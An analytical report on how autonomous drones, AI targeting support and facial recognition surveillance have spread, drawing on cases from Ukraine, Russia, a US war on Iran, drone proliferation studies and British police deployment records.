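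Ukraine reportedly took that step in the 2024 trial by Kokhanovskyy's company. Small Wars Journal places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in the east. The government has not confirmed the report, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. But Fedorov told Kramer in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. The drone was not yet in mass production.

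Before the trial became public, CSIS had conducted dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers and concluded that decisions to engage targets remained "squarely in the human domain".

Russia's main example is the V2U loitering munition. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia "has likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian analysts found that the captured drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need but had enough computing power to recognize objects. Observers also saw V2Us pick targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognize one another.

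In mid-May 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That is too many for a one-off trial but very few for this war, in which Ukraine alone built an average of more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024. Beskrestnov thought Russia was also using these flights to train the drone's AI, which suggests that the deployment was as much a large experiment as routine use.

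### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, about six Russian drones flew toward a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. They were Molniyas, mass-produced fixed-wing drones that look like model airplanes, and none was transmitting radio signals. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

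*The New York Times* published the investigators' findings on August 24, and other outlets carried the story as Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The Ukrainian experts and officials who examined the wreckage reported no antennas, so a pilot could not have flown the drone by radio. It carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer sold to students and developers. The computer's contents were unencrypted. Investigators found images of the terrain, which the drone could match with its camera view to stay on course, and code listing the types of object the drone had been trained to recognize and attack, such as propane tanks. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular gas station and that its software had chosen the exact target there, most likely the tanks.

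The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, and the radio silence supports this. An explosion can destroy an antenna, but Ukraine had found the same combination of camera, computer and no antenna in earlier wreckage. The lack of a pilot doesn't show that the drone chose its own target, because armies have long sent missiles and drones to fixed coordinates.

The minicomputer is weaker evidence of autonomous AI than it first appears, because matching terrain images also takes a computer. Kateryna Bondar, however, told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The Insider notes that Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. Its presence alone does not show whether it was used to pick targets or only to match terrain images.

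The code matters most, because a list of things to attack has little use in a weapon that only flies to coordinates. If Ukrainian officials read the code correctly, Russia built this drone to choose among objects. But the code shows only what the drone could do. To establish what it did on July 6, investigators would need flight data showing which object the software had locked onto, and the words "most likely" suggest that they inferred the target. The point of impact doesn't identify the target either, because neither a person nor the software was aiming at the wall, and the drone may have crashed before it had selected anything.

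Independent checks covered only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who are at war with the country that launched the drone. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon more modestly as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

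The evidence is strong that Russia was testing drones that pick an object within an area a person has chosen, and fairly good that this drone was one of them. There is very little evidence about what the software had selected when the drone hit the building. The Pentagon's classification depends on how broad the operators' instructions were, and wreckage cannot show that either.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, but Bondar's April report mentions civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier victims were only wounded, or if the evidence about their deaths was weaker, but the April report is a reason for caution about the word "first". An autonomous weapon with no operator may leave no control log or video feed, as Small Wars Journal observes, so earlier cases could easily have gone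 unnoticed.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 showed how far AI targeting support had advanced. Maven, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and marks possible targets for people to review. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy also spoke of up to 1,000 targets a day in an AFP report, which Gulf News published as *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

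A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this does not prove that people approved them without checking. If each target got ten minutes of one person's attention, the work would take about 167 hours, or seven people working at a time around the clock. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. The rate does show that an army can approve strikes much faster than a small staff could check them properly, so the quality of review depends on how many reviewers there were and how long they spent. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked in the same AFP report whether such operators exercise their own judgment or only rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations.

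One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The software reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

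These accounts can all be partly true. If an old record listed the school as a military building, planners with paper maps could have made the same mistake. Software would still have contributed if it presented the old record as more reliable than it was, or if the work moved too fast for anyone to check a recent image. Because people ordered the strike, Minab is not evidence of how quickly autonomous weapons are spreading.

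Targeting support has been easier to adopt than autonomous weapons. It runs on computers and networks that a headquarters already has, it does not have to survive jamming on board a small drone, and a commander can use it without giving up the final decision. Even so, the system behind the strikes on Iran was about nine years old. It began in 2017 as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which was first meant to search drone video with software.

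### The stages reached by late 2026

| Technology | Stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance on cheap drones | Routinely used by Ukraine and Russia | Bulk purchases from 2024; use at scale on both sides by 2026 |
| Autonomous drones that hunt people or vehicles | First used; possibly routine in Russia | Daily V2U attacks in 2025; Molniya tests in 2026; Ukrainian trials |
| Targeting support | Routinely used by the United States; possibly widespread | Maven in Iran; de Roucy-Rochegonde's description of such systems as "already widely deployed" |

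Russia's entry is uncertain because it depends on what counts as normal equipment. Dozens of V2U attacks a day look routine, but Ukrainian officials still described the Molniya's targeting system as experimental more than a year later. Gulf News also mentions analysts who say US forces used autonomous weapons in Iran, but it names no weapon or attack, so there is too little detail to score the claim. The same report says autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread use, and nothing in the record from Ukraine or Iran contradicts this.

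### Would the pace hold without a war?

Ukraine and Russia moved quickly because the war weakened most of the obstacles that slow peacetime programs. Russian volunteers and civilian engineers built drones in garages without waiting for a formal requirement, and the state paid for mass production of the ones that worked at the front. Bondar traces this pattern in the Molniya. Fedorov told Kramer that drones and other new technology rose from 60 to 90 percent of Ukraine's weapons procurement budget. Developers built their software on free, open-source vision models and trained it on combat footage.

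The armies also saved time on testing, mostly by accepting weapons whose error rate they did not know. At 30 to 50 flights a day, Russia's V2U drones could complete the roughly 3,000 trials required by a one-in-a-thousand error standard in only two to three months. But a flight counts as a trial only if someone learns how it ended, and the makers learn little from a drone that sends nothing back and destroys itself, unless another drone films the attack.

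Cheap chips and better vision software arrived in the same years as the war, so the war may have contributed less to the spread of AI weapons than it appears. But the United States had the same chips and far more money, and its Replicator program still fell far short of its target, which suggests that technology alone was not enough.

The pressure toward autonomy comes from wars in which each side can jam the other's radios and is running short of soldiers. American forces fought for two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan without that pressure, against enemies who did little or no jamming. The US company Skydio designed its X2 drone to military requirements from that period, with fixed radio frequencies, and the drone did badly against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Skydio's engineers had warned of this, according to CSIS. The company made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and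 built a successor that can resist jamming and fly without GPS.

If the fighting in Ukraine stopped, the modules, code and factories would remain, and companies would keep improving and selling the technology. Routine use would probably slow, because peacetime commanders don't have to replace pilots whose signals are jammed and have much less tolerance for a drone that hits an apartment building. Recognition software also needs constant retraining as the enemy changes camouflage and decoys, so it would slowly go out of date without new combat footage. An army could still reach routine use within months of a new war, because it would start with working software and a stock of drones. A five-year warning about autonomous weapons is therefore partly a forecast of whether two armies that can jam each other will be at war during those five years.

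## How military technology spreads to other countries and armed groups

Even if Russia's daily V2U attacks count as routine use, nine more states or armed groups would have to follow before autonomous weapons that hunt people or vehicles became widespread. These newcomers could skip most of the development by buying such a weapon, copying it or getting it from an ally. The precedents are mixed, since armed drones spread well beyond what leading skeptics expected, but far fewer countries built nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared.

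### Money and organization

The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military inventions spread quickly and others hardly spread at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that an adopter needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Poorer states do without expensive inventions or ally with someone who has them. Few armies adopt an invention that would disrupt their established habits, even at a low price.

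Terminal guidance on a cheap attack drone is easy to adopt by both measures. The computer is cheap and shortens training, and a unit that already uses drones can add the module without otherwise changing how it operates. The theory therefore predicts that this kind of guidance will spread fast, to armed groups as well as states.

Letting the same drone choose its own targets costs little more but is a bigger change for the organization. Commanders have to accept attacks that nobody approved, lawyers have to rewrite the rules, and someone has to find out how often the software makes mistakes. An armed group that doesn't mind hitting the wrong people can skip all of that, so it can adopt these weapons more easily than a military that does mind.

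A coordinated swarm, in which drones share information and divide targets among themselves, is harder still. A hundred drones at an assumed $1,000 each would cost $100,000. Morocco agreed to pay $70 million for 13 Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties*, so the swarm would cost about 2 percent as much as one TB2. The main obstacles are technical and organizational. The drones have to exchange data while the enemy jams them, and the army needs people who can plan a mission for a hundred aircraft, keep them away from friendly troops and repair the software between attacks. By Horowitz's reasoning, swarms should stay with a few well-organized forces for longer, unless a manufacturer learns to sell the difficult parts as a package.

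The theory is better at comparing how easily technologies spread than at predicting when they will spread. Prices are easy to look up, but scholars have no agreed measure of an organization's readiness to change. To explain which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, Horowitz used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected that size was a better sign. Because experts still disagree about how to measure readiness in past cases, they can hardly use it to predict the year in which a new technology will spread.

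### The case that drone warfare would not spread

The Gillis also made the best-known argument that drone warfare would not spread widely. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) disputes the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. The Gillis argued that advanced drones are hard to design and build, and that a country that acquires them still needs infrastructure to operate them and people experienced in coordinating many complex systems, both of which most countries lack. An excerpt, which they published as *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, concludes that "the employment of drone strikes would still not proliferate".

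*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), the Gillis' reply to critics, also argued that even if more than 80 countries had both the drones and the support, simple countermeasures such as rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of that time.

### From three states to 54

The longest-running counts cover large, reusable, remotely piloted drones such as the American Reaper and the TB2. They leave out the small one-way attack drones that dominate the war in Ukraine.

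| Date | States with armed drones | Source | New states per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues | |
| End of 2019 | 21 | Horowitz and colleagues | 2 |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK | About 5 |
| November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK | Between 3 and 4 |

The first two figures come from Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. The others come from the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) and *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). The two teams keep separate lists, so the rate of five a year is rough. The Australian Army Research Centre gives a much higher count of 118 countries with armed drones "today", up from more than 40 by 2024. That increase is too large for two years, so the higher count must include smaller types of drone.

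The United States carried out its first strike with an armed Predator in November 2001. According to the dates in Drone Wars UK's list, the tenth state obtained armed drones about 14 years later, in about 2015, and the next 44 obtained them in only 11 years. A warning in 2001 that armed drones would be widespread within five years would have been badly wrong, while the same warning in 2011 would have been nearly right.

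Chinese exports explain much of the change. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, recorded which countries pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019 and tested what they had in common. Countries facing security threats such as terrorism were more likely to pursue the drones, as were countries seeking status. Up to 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the study attributes to China's arrival as a seller. Growing demand alone would not obviously explain why the increase favored autocracies. Of the 18 countries that first obtained armed drones in those years, 11 bought from China, while the United States exported them to just one, as Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2020.

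Eighteen adopters is a small sample, and the data stop before Turkey transformed the market. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK. They include Poland, Romania and Croatia as well as Mali and Chad, so the link with autocracy has probably weakened. Sezer and Gumrukcu (2026) report in *Analysis-Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift* that Turkey's weapons appeal to many buyers because they are cheaper, arrive faster and are easier to adapt than the alternatives. China is still in the market. Small Wars Journal (2026) counted 587 drones from China and 291 from Turkey in Africa, although Turkey's TB2 is the most widely distributed model there.

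### How the Gillis' argument held up

The forecast about drone strikes proved wrong within about five years. From 2009 to 2018, American operations caused the vast majority of drone deaths. By 2021 the American share had fallen to 16 percent, and drone attacks took place in 46 conflicts across 26 countries (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025, *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*).

One reason is that sellers supply the skills that buyers lack. Qatar's pilots trained for four months, and the manufacturer promised two years of support. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in a war that autumn, so soon after the order that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Many buyers also didn't need the global network that supports American strikes. In an earlier count, Drone Wars UK found that 15 countries had used armed drones inside their own borders and 12 against targets in other states.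 *Unmanned Ambitions*, a study by the Dutch peace organization PAX, notes that cheaper drones can carry out strikes without complex satellite systems. According to IISS (2026), a London research institute, some attack drones in Ukraine and Russia have carried SIM cards to connect to the enemy's mobile phone network, though it is unclear how widely either side does this.

Parts of the argument still hold. The claim that armed drones are hard to build is supported by India, which gave up on its own in 2024 after more than a decade of work, and Indonesia, which canceled one after at least seven years. Some of the 54 states also barely operate their drones. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its fleet, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige. Foreigners probably fly the drones in Libya and possibly those in Somalia. Excluding these six states still leaves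 48.

The Gillis were also partly right that drones are vulnerable. Ukraine lost at least eight TB2s, and observers have seen few or none in action since August 2022. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, had likewise expected air defenses to keep drones from deciding wars between states. But Azerbaijan destroyed $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment with TB2s, and other countries bought them despite their vulnerability.

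Armies began using drones before they could use them well, and the main forecasting mistake was to assume that they would wait. After a Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival in December 2023, Nigeria kept its drones and arranged to buy more. Autonomous weapons could spread in the same way, even with error rates that a careful military would reject.

### Armed groups

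Armed groups have adopted drones faster than states have. Schwartz and colleagues report that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 five years earlier, while the number of armed groups that had carried out a drone attack rose from six to 91. A single attack is enough to be counted, so the figure of 91 overstates how many groups have a working drone force, though some do. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was making its own drones in Syria by 2019, and an engineer with a rebel force in Myanmar can build them in a cave from 3-D printed parts and pieces of Chinese commercial drones.

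JNIM, al Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, shows how quickly an armed group can improve its use of drones. In September 2023 it dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). JNIM's separatist allies in Mali say that Ukrainians gave them a 30-day training course in 2023 and that they first used one-way attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups. The drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and experts told the reporters that the groups buy commercial models and have them smuggled into the desert.

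Human pilots fly these drones, so this is not evidence that autonomous weapons have reached the Sahel. It does show that the need for skilled pilots delayed the drones' spread only briefly, and terminal guidance would shorten that delay further.

### AI guidance beyond Ukraine and Russia

Foreign suppliers have given drones to both sides in Sudan's civil war. According to Schwartz and colleagues, Iran has sent the army Mohajer-6 and Zajil-3 drones, and the United Arab Emirates has given Chinese Wing Loong II and FH-95 drones to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. Drone Wars UK adds reports of Turkish Akincis. The best-known of these models are remotely piloted, and neither source describes a drone in Sudan that chose its own target. Elsewhere, the strongest candidates for drones that did so remain the Kargu-2 in Libya, though that case is unproven, and Israeli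 loitering munitions.

This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that AI guidance is absent, because Sudan has no equivalent of the Ukrainian specialists who take apart captured drones and publish what they find. Witnesses can't establish whether a drone used AI guidance either, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya. A better reason to think AI guidance is still rare in Africa's wars is that its main advantage is defeating jamming, so a group whose enemy does little jamming has little use for it. That could change as African armies buy jammers.

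Drones that could be fitted with autonomous guidance are already on sale. The Turkish company Skydagger has exported small attack drones to more than 30 countries, according to *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı* (Yıldırım, 2026), and showed them at an arms fair in Mali's capital in November 2026. Its ten-inch model counters jamming with a resistant radio link rather than autonomous guidance.

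### Commercial parts and export controls

The main international limit on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987. Under this informal understanding, 35 mostly Western states refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* explains that the regime's founders expected drones to serve as another delivery vehicle. Skydagger's ten-inch drone falls far below those thresholds, carrying three kilograms for ten kilometers. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that no binding agreement specifically covers armed drones.

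Even for large drones, buyers who were refused mostly went to other suppliers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought from China, and later from Turkey, after the United States turned them down, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*. In 2020 the United States announced that it would reinterpret the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) so that it could sell more drones.

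Components are harder to control. The Nvidia minicomputer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia is not on sale in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry points out. Governments could still raise the computer's price or trace some of the middlemen, which might matter to a state that wants hundreds of thousands of units but would hardly affect a group that needs fifty. Customs checks also cannot stop copies of the software from crossing borders.

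### Nuclear weapons, which spread less than people feared

In a presidential debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Five had nuclear weapons by then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In March 1963, as president, Kennedy said 15 to 25 nations might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, Israel had almost certainly joined the five, India had tested a device, and South Africa was at or near its first bomb, which makes eight at most. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

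In *Predicting Proliferation*, a 2009 paper for the Brookings Institution, Moeed Yusuf collected decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons. He found that the weapons had spread more slowly than most experts expected, partly because the forecasters were alarmist and partly because many states that could have built a bomb had good reasons not to. A Pentagon memorandum from February 1963 illustrates the second reason. It named eight countries that would probably be able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. This was a reasonable judgment of their ability, but only China, India and Israel went on to build the weapons.

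Some of these forecasts were wrong from the start, while others may have failed partly because governments prevented the outcome. The treaty that bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, so it can't explain why Kennedy's prediction for 1964 failed. That prediction was an overestimate, unless "capacity" meant only the ability to build a bomb. Kennedy used his 1963 warning to argue for a ban on nuclear tests, and governments then spent years trying to stop it from coming true. Sweden ended its weapons research and joined the treaty, and American pressure helped to stop programs in South Korea and Taiwan. Canada had the ability early but never seriously tried to build a weapon. Fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than Kennedy warned, probably partly because of prevention and partly because of forecasting error, but there is no way to measure how much each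 contributed.

The spread of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the spread of AI weapons because a nuclear bomb needs fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough for one bomb. Producing either takes a large, expensive plant that few companies can equip and that spies and inspectors have a fair chance of finding. Inspectors can also weigh the material to check whether any is missing. A drone's vision module needs no material that is as hard to produce or as easy to track. A state can acquire one without building anything visible to a satellite, and its neighbors may not learn of the decision until the drone attacks.

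Nuclear weapons serve mainly to deter, so a country under American protection could do without its own. But an ally's promise of protection can't replace attack drones, which armies use every day at the front.

Dozens of countries could put target-selection software on a drone within five years, but some will choose not to, just as buyers of South Korea's sentry gun asked for a lock that requires a person to authorize firing. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to rely on that restraint, because inspectors would have little material to count. Robin Geiss, the UN disarmament researcher, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

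## How fast AI surveillance has spread

AI surveillance has spread sooner than autonomous weapons, though the evidence is much better for some forms of surveillance than for others. That order is unsurprising, partly because surveillance is easier to define and partly because it needs less new equipment. A police force that adopts facial recognition usually already has street cameras, a mugshot database and officers with phones, so it mainly needs software. An army that wants autonomous drones has to buy every one and replace those it uses.

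### From a face to an alert

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, divides facial recognition into three steps. Software first finds a face in an image. It then turns the face's features into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. Finally, it compares that template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. In live facial recognition, the stored templates form a watchlist, and a score above a set threshold alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police set the threshold at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

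Much of the rest of the facial recognition chain existed before the software worked well. Britain's national police database holds over 16.5 million facial records, and forces have also searched the passport database, which has pictures of more than 45 million people. When a better algorithm comes out, police can apply it to all the old photographs.

The United States did something similar with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced in 2025. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app returns a name, a date of birth and any deportation order. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app links records that the State Department, the border agency, the FBI and individual states already held.

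### Errors in tests and in crowds

Facial recognition software improved most between 2014 and 2018. The US standards agency NIST tested algorithms on photos their developers had not seen. Given one photo of a person, each algorithm searched a large database for another. The search failed 5 percent of the time in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018, according to NIST (2018). The failure rate fell by 20 percent over the first four years and by 95 percent over the next four, when it roughly halved each year. The cause was a switch to convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from examples.

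The best results came from good portraits. In the full evaluation, NIST warned that for at least 10 percent of images, mostly old or poor-quality ones, the software could not tell a correct match from a false one, so a person had to judge.

In NIST's 2024 tests, the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of matches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The threshold was strict enough that only one in a thousand searches for people outside the database produced a false match. The headline 2018 figure of 0.2 percent only required the right face to come first, so the technology has improved more than the two figures suggest. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that the American developer ROC had a miss rate just below "0.001 percent" on border photos in August 2025,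 but this is probably a fraction misprinted as a percentage, in which case the rate was just below 0.1 percent. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it came first in most scenarios in the August 2026 round. Because the leading systems now miss so few matches on good photographs, a police force's results depend more on its cameras, watchlist and threshold than on which of the leading companies it chooses.

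The Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition cameras at four sites around London's Notting Hill Carnival on August 30 and 31, 2026. The site figures in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to about 293,000 faces scanned, 221 alerts and 129 arrests, with a watchlist of about 18,700 people. Officers confirmed one alert as false.

The expected number of false alerts is the number of faces scanned multiplied by the share wrongly flagged. The Met's rate in 2024–25 was 0.0003 percent, which predicts 0.9 false alerts at the carnival, very close to the actual result. At a rate of one in a thousand, as in NEC's test, there would have been 293 false alerts, more than half of all alerts. The record cannot show how many people on the watchlist the system missed, and a strict threshold makes misses more likely.

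False matches also become more likely as the number of stored faces grows. From January to mid-October 2026, the Met recorded 17 confirmed false alerts among about 4.6 million faces. With around 18,000 people on the watchlist, that is one false alert for roughly every five billion comparisons. Mobile Fortify draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). At London's error rate per comparison, about one in five searches of a database that size would produce a false match. The app's real rate will differ, because it takes closer pictures, uses its own threshold and may not search every image each time. Even so, London's record doesn't show that searches of a whole country's photographs are reliable.

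The errors may also fall unevenly. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2024–25 report involved Black people, an imbalance that the force called statistically insignificant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. On a simple calculation, the force is right only if about half the people who passed the cameras were Black. If the share was 40 percent, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1 percent of the time. An unbiased algorithm could still produce this imbalance if Black people were overrepresented on the watchlist, since people who look alike are the most easily confused.

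### Counting countries

The best-known count of AI surveillance comes from Steven Feldstein, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), he found it in at least 75 of 176 countries, and 64 of those 75 had facial recognition. His 2022 update, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, raised the total to 97 countries, including 52 democracies. The total grew by almost nine countries a year, compared with about five a year for armed drones in their fastest period.

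Feldstein counted four kinds of system: facial recognition, "smart city" sensor networks, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. He included a country if public sources documented that it had at least one. His dataset, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, does not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. Most of its sources date from 2017 or later, so some of the growth may reflect better reporting, and a documented system might be a pilot in one city. But even if only one in six of the 64 countries with facial recognition used it routinely in 2019, that would be ten countries, enough for the technology to count as widespread.

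Facial recognition may have become widespread about five years after NIST reported mediocre results in 2014. Armed drones took about 14 years after the first American strike to reach a tenth country. This fits a general finding that information technologies are easier to forecast than most others.

### China's deadline and its exports

In May 2015 nine Chinese government bodies set 2020 as the deadline for a video network that would cover all "key public areas", share its footage across the country and work around the clock. The Pentagon and Congress had set similar deadlines for unmanned weapons.

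China met part of this goal. The market research firm IHS Markit estimated that the country had about 350 million surveillance cameras in 2018, including private ones, and forecast more than 560 million by 2021. Outsiders cannot check the claim of complete coverage, because local officials had a good deal of say over which areas were "key". Sharing was harder to achieve. In 2018 *The New York Times* described Chinese surveillance as a patchwork of separate local systems, which left only two years to join them all. China appears to have reached routine use well before the deadline, but it probably did not complete the network. By contrast, the US had achieved almost none of Congress's goals for unmanned aircraft and vehicles when their deadlines passed.

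Chinese police were also large buyers of facial recognition. In a series of studies, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 news reports of local unrest. They found that local police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the purchases reduced protests, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little to do with earlier police budgets. Fine weather set off fewer protests where police had bought more of the technology. *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2022), which summarizes the earlier work, reports that companies with police contracts went on to develop more new software, so repression helped to advance the technology. One weakness of the research is that the press may report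 fewer protests where surveillance is heavy.

The same team then collected 1,636 AI export deals that reached 136 countries. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (2023) attributes 201 facial recognition deals to China and 128 to the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues checked whether this simply reflected whom China trades with, and their abstract reports no such pattern in other advanced Chinese technologies or in American AI. The 2025 version adds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI in general.

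The purchases coincide with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but they may not have caused it, because a government that is already becoming more repressive has a reason to buy surveillance systems. A signed deal also doesn't show that the buyer uses the system routinely. Countries could import a working system, as buyers of Turkish drones did, instead of developing their own, and this matters most for how fast the technology spreads.

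### Britain, the best-documented case

Police in England and Wales have used live facial recognition since 2015, with trials in London from 2016 and in south Wales from 2017. Forces publish records of each deployment, so outsiders can follow the growth year by year.

| Period | Faces scanned | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 2.4 million | England and Wales |
| 2024 | 4.6 to 4.7 million | England and Wales |
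| 2025 | About 7 million, with most counts ending in November | England and Wales |
| January 6 to October 16, 2026 | About 4.6 million | London only |

*Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* (Liberty Investigates, 2025) found that the number of faces scanned more than doubled in 2024, which gives the 2023 limit. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calculated the 2025 total by adding up police records. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) gives an industry consultancy's count that supports this total. It says police scanned 10.3 million faces from the start of 2024 to late September 2025, which leaves between 5 and 6 million for the first nine months of 2025.

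These figures count faces scanned rather than individual people, so a commuter who passes the same van every week is counted each time. There is no official national total to compare them with. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, held no data on how many people police had scanned, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026).

London's Metropolitan Police scanned about as many faces in the first nine and a half months of 2026 as police across England and Wales did in all of 2024. Its daily average was nearly 50 percent higher than in 2025. It carried out 295 deployments, about one a day, so its use of the technology is clearly routine.

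The technology is at an earlier stage elsewhere in the country. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, according to POST. In January the Home Office announced 40 more vans, enough to bring it to every force. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that the Met used it at a protest for the first time in May. The Met's record lists a deployment at King's Cross on the Saturday of the protest, with 13,111 faces scanned and three arrests.

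London's Metropolitan Police is extending live facial recognition to fixed cameras. In a six-month pilot in the borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed cameras on lampposts, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met reported one false alert but had not published its full evaluation when Statewatch wrote. The Met plans to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street, the city's main shopping street, in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

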